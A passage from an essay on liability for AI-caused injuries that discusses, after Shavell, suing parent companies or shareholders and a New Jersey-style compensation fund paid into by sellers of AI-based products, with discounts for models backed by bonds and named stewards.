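A law could also let a claimant sue the firm's parent company or shareholders. Shavell finds that this reduces risk to the extent that they have their own assets at stake and can control what the firm does. An investor with a seat on the board might meet both conditions, but someone with a few shares would not. American courts seldom set limited liability aside in this way, and doing so more often would discourage investment in new firms.

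Uninsured drivers cause a similar problem, and Shavell describes how some American states have dealt with it. New Jersey, for example, set up a fund for people injured by drivers who could not pay, with contributions from other drivers' insurers. A fund for AI injuries could collect money from businesses that sell products built on AI models. If 1,000 sellers of medical software paid $20,000 a year each, the fund could pay for ten injuries as costly as this patient's every year. The EU's new Product Liability Directive already allows such schemes.

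Such a fund would compensate the patient even if no one could identify the model's developer. On its own, it would not make the next developer more careful, since that developer might never pay into it. But the fund could charge sellers less if they used models with a prepaid bond and a named steward. That would give sellers a reason to prefer those models, and give developers who wanted their models in commercial products a reason to arrange both before release.
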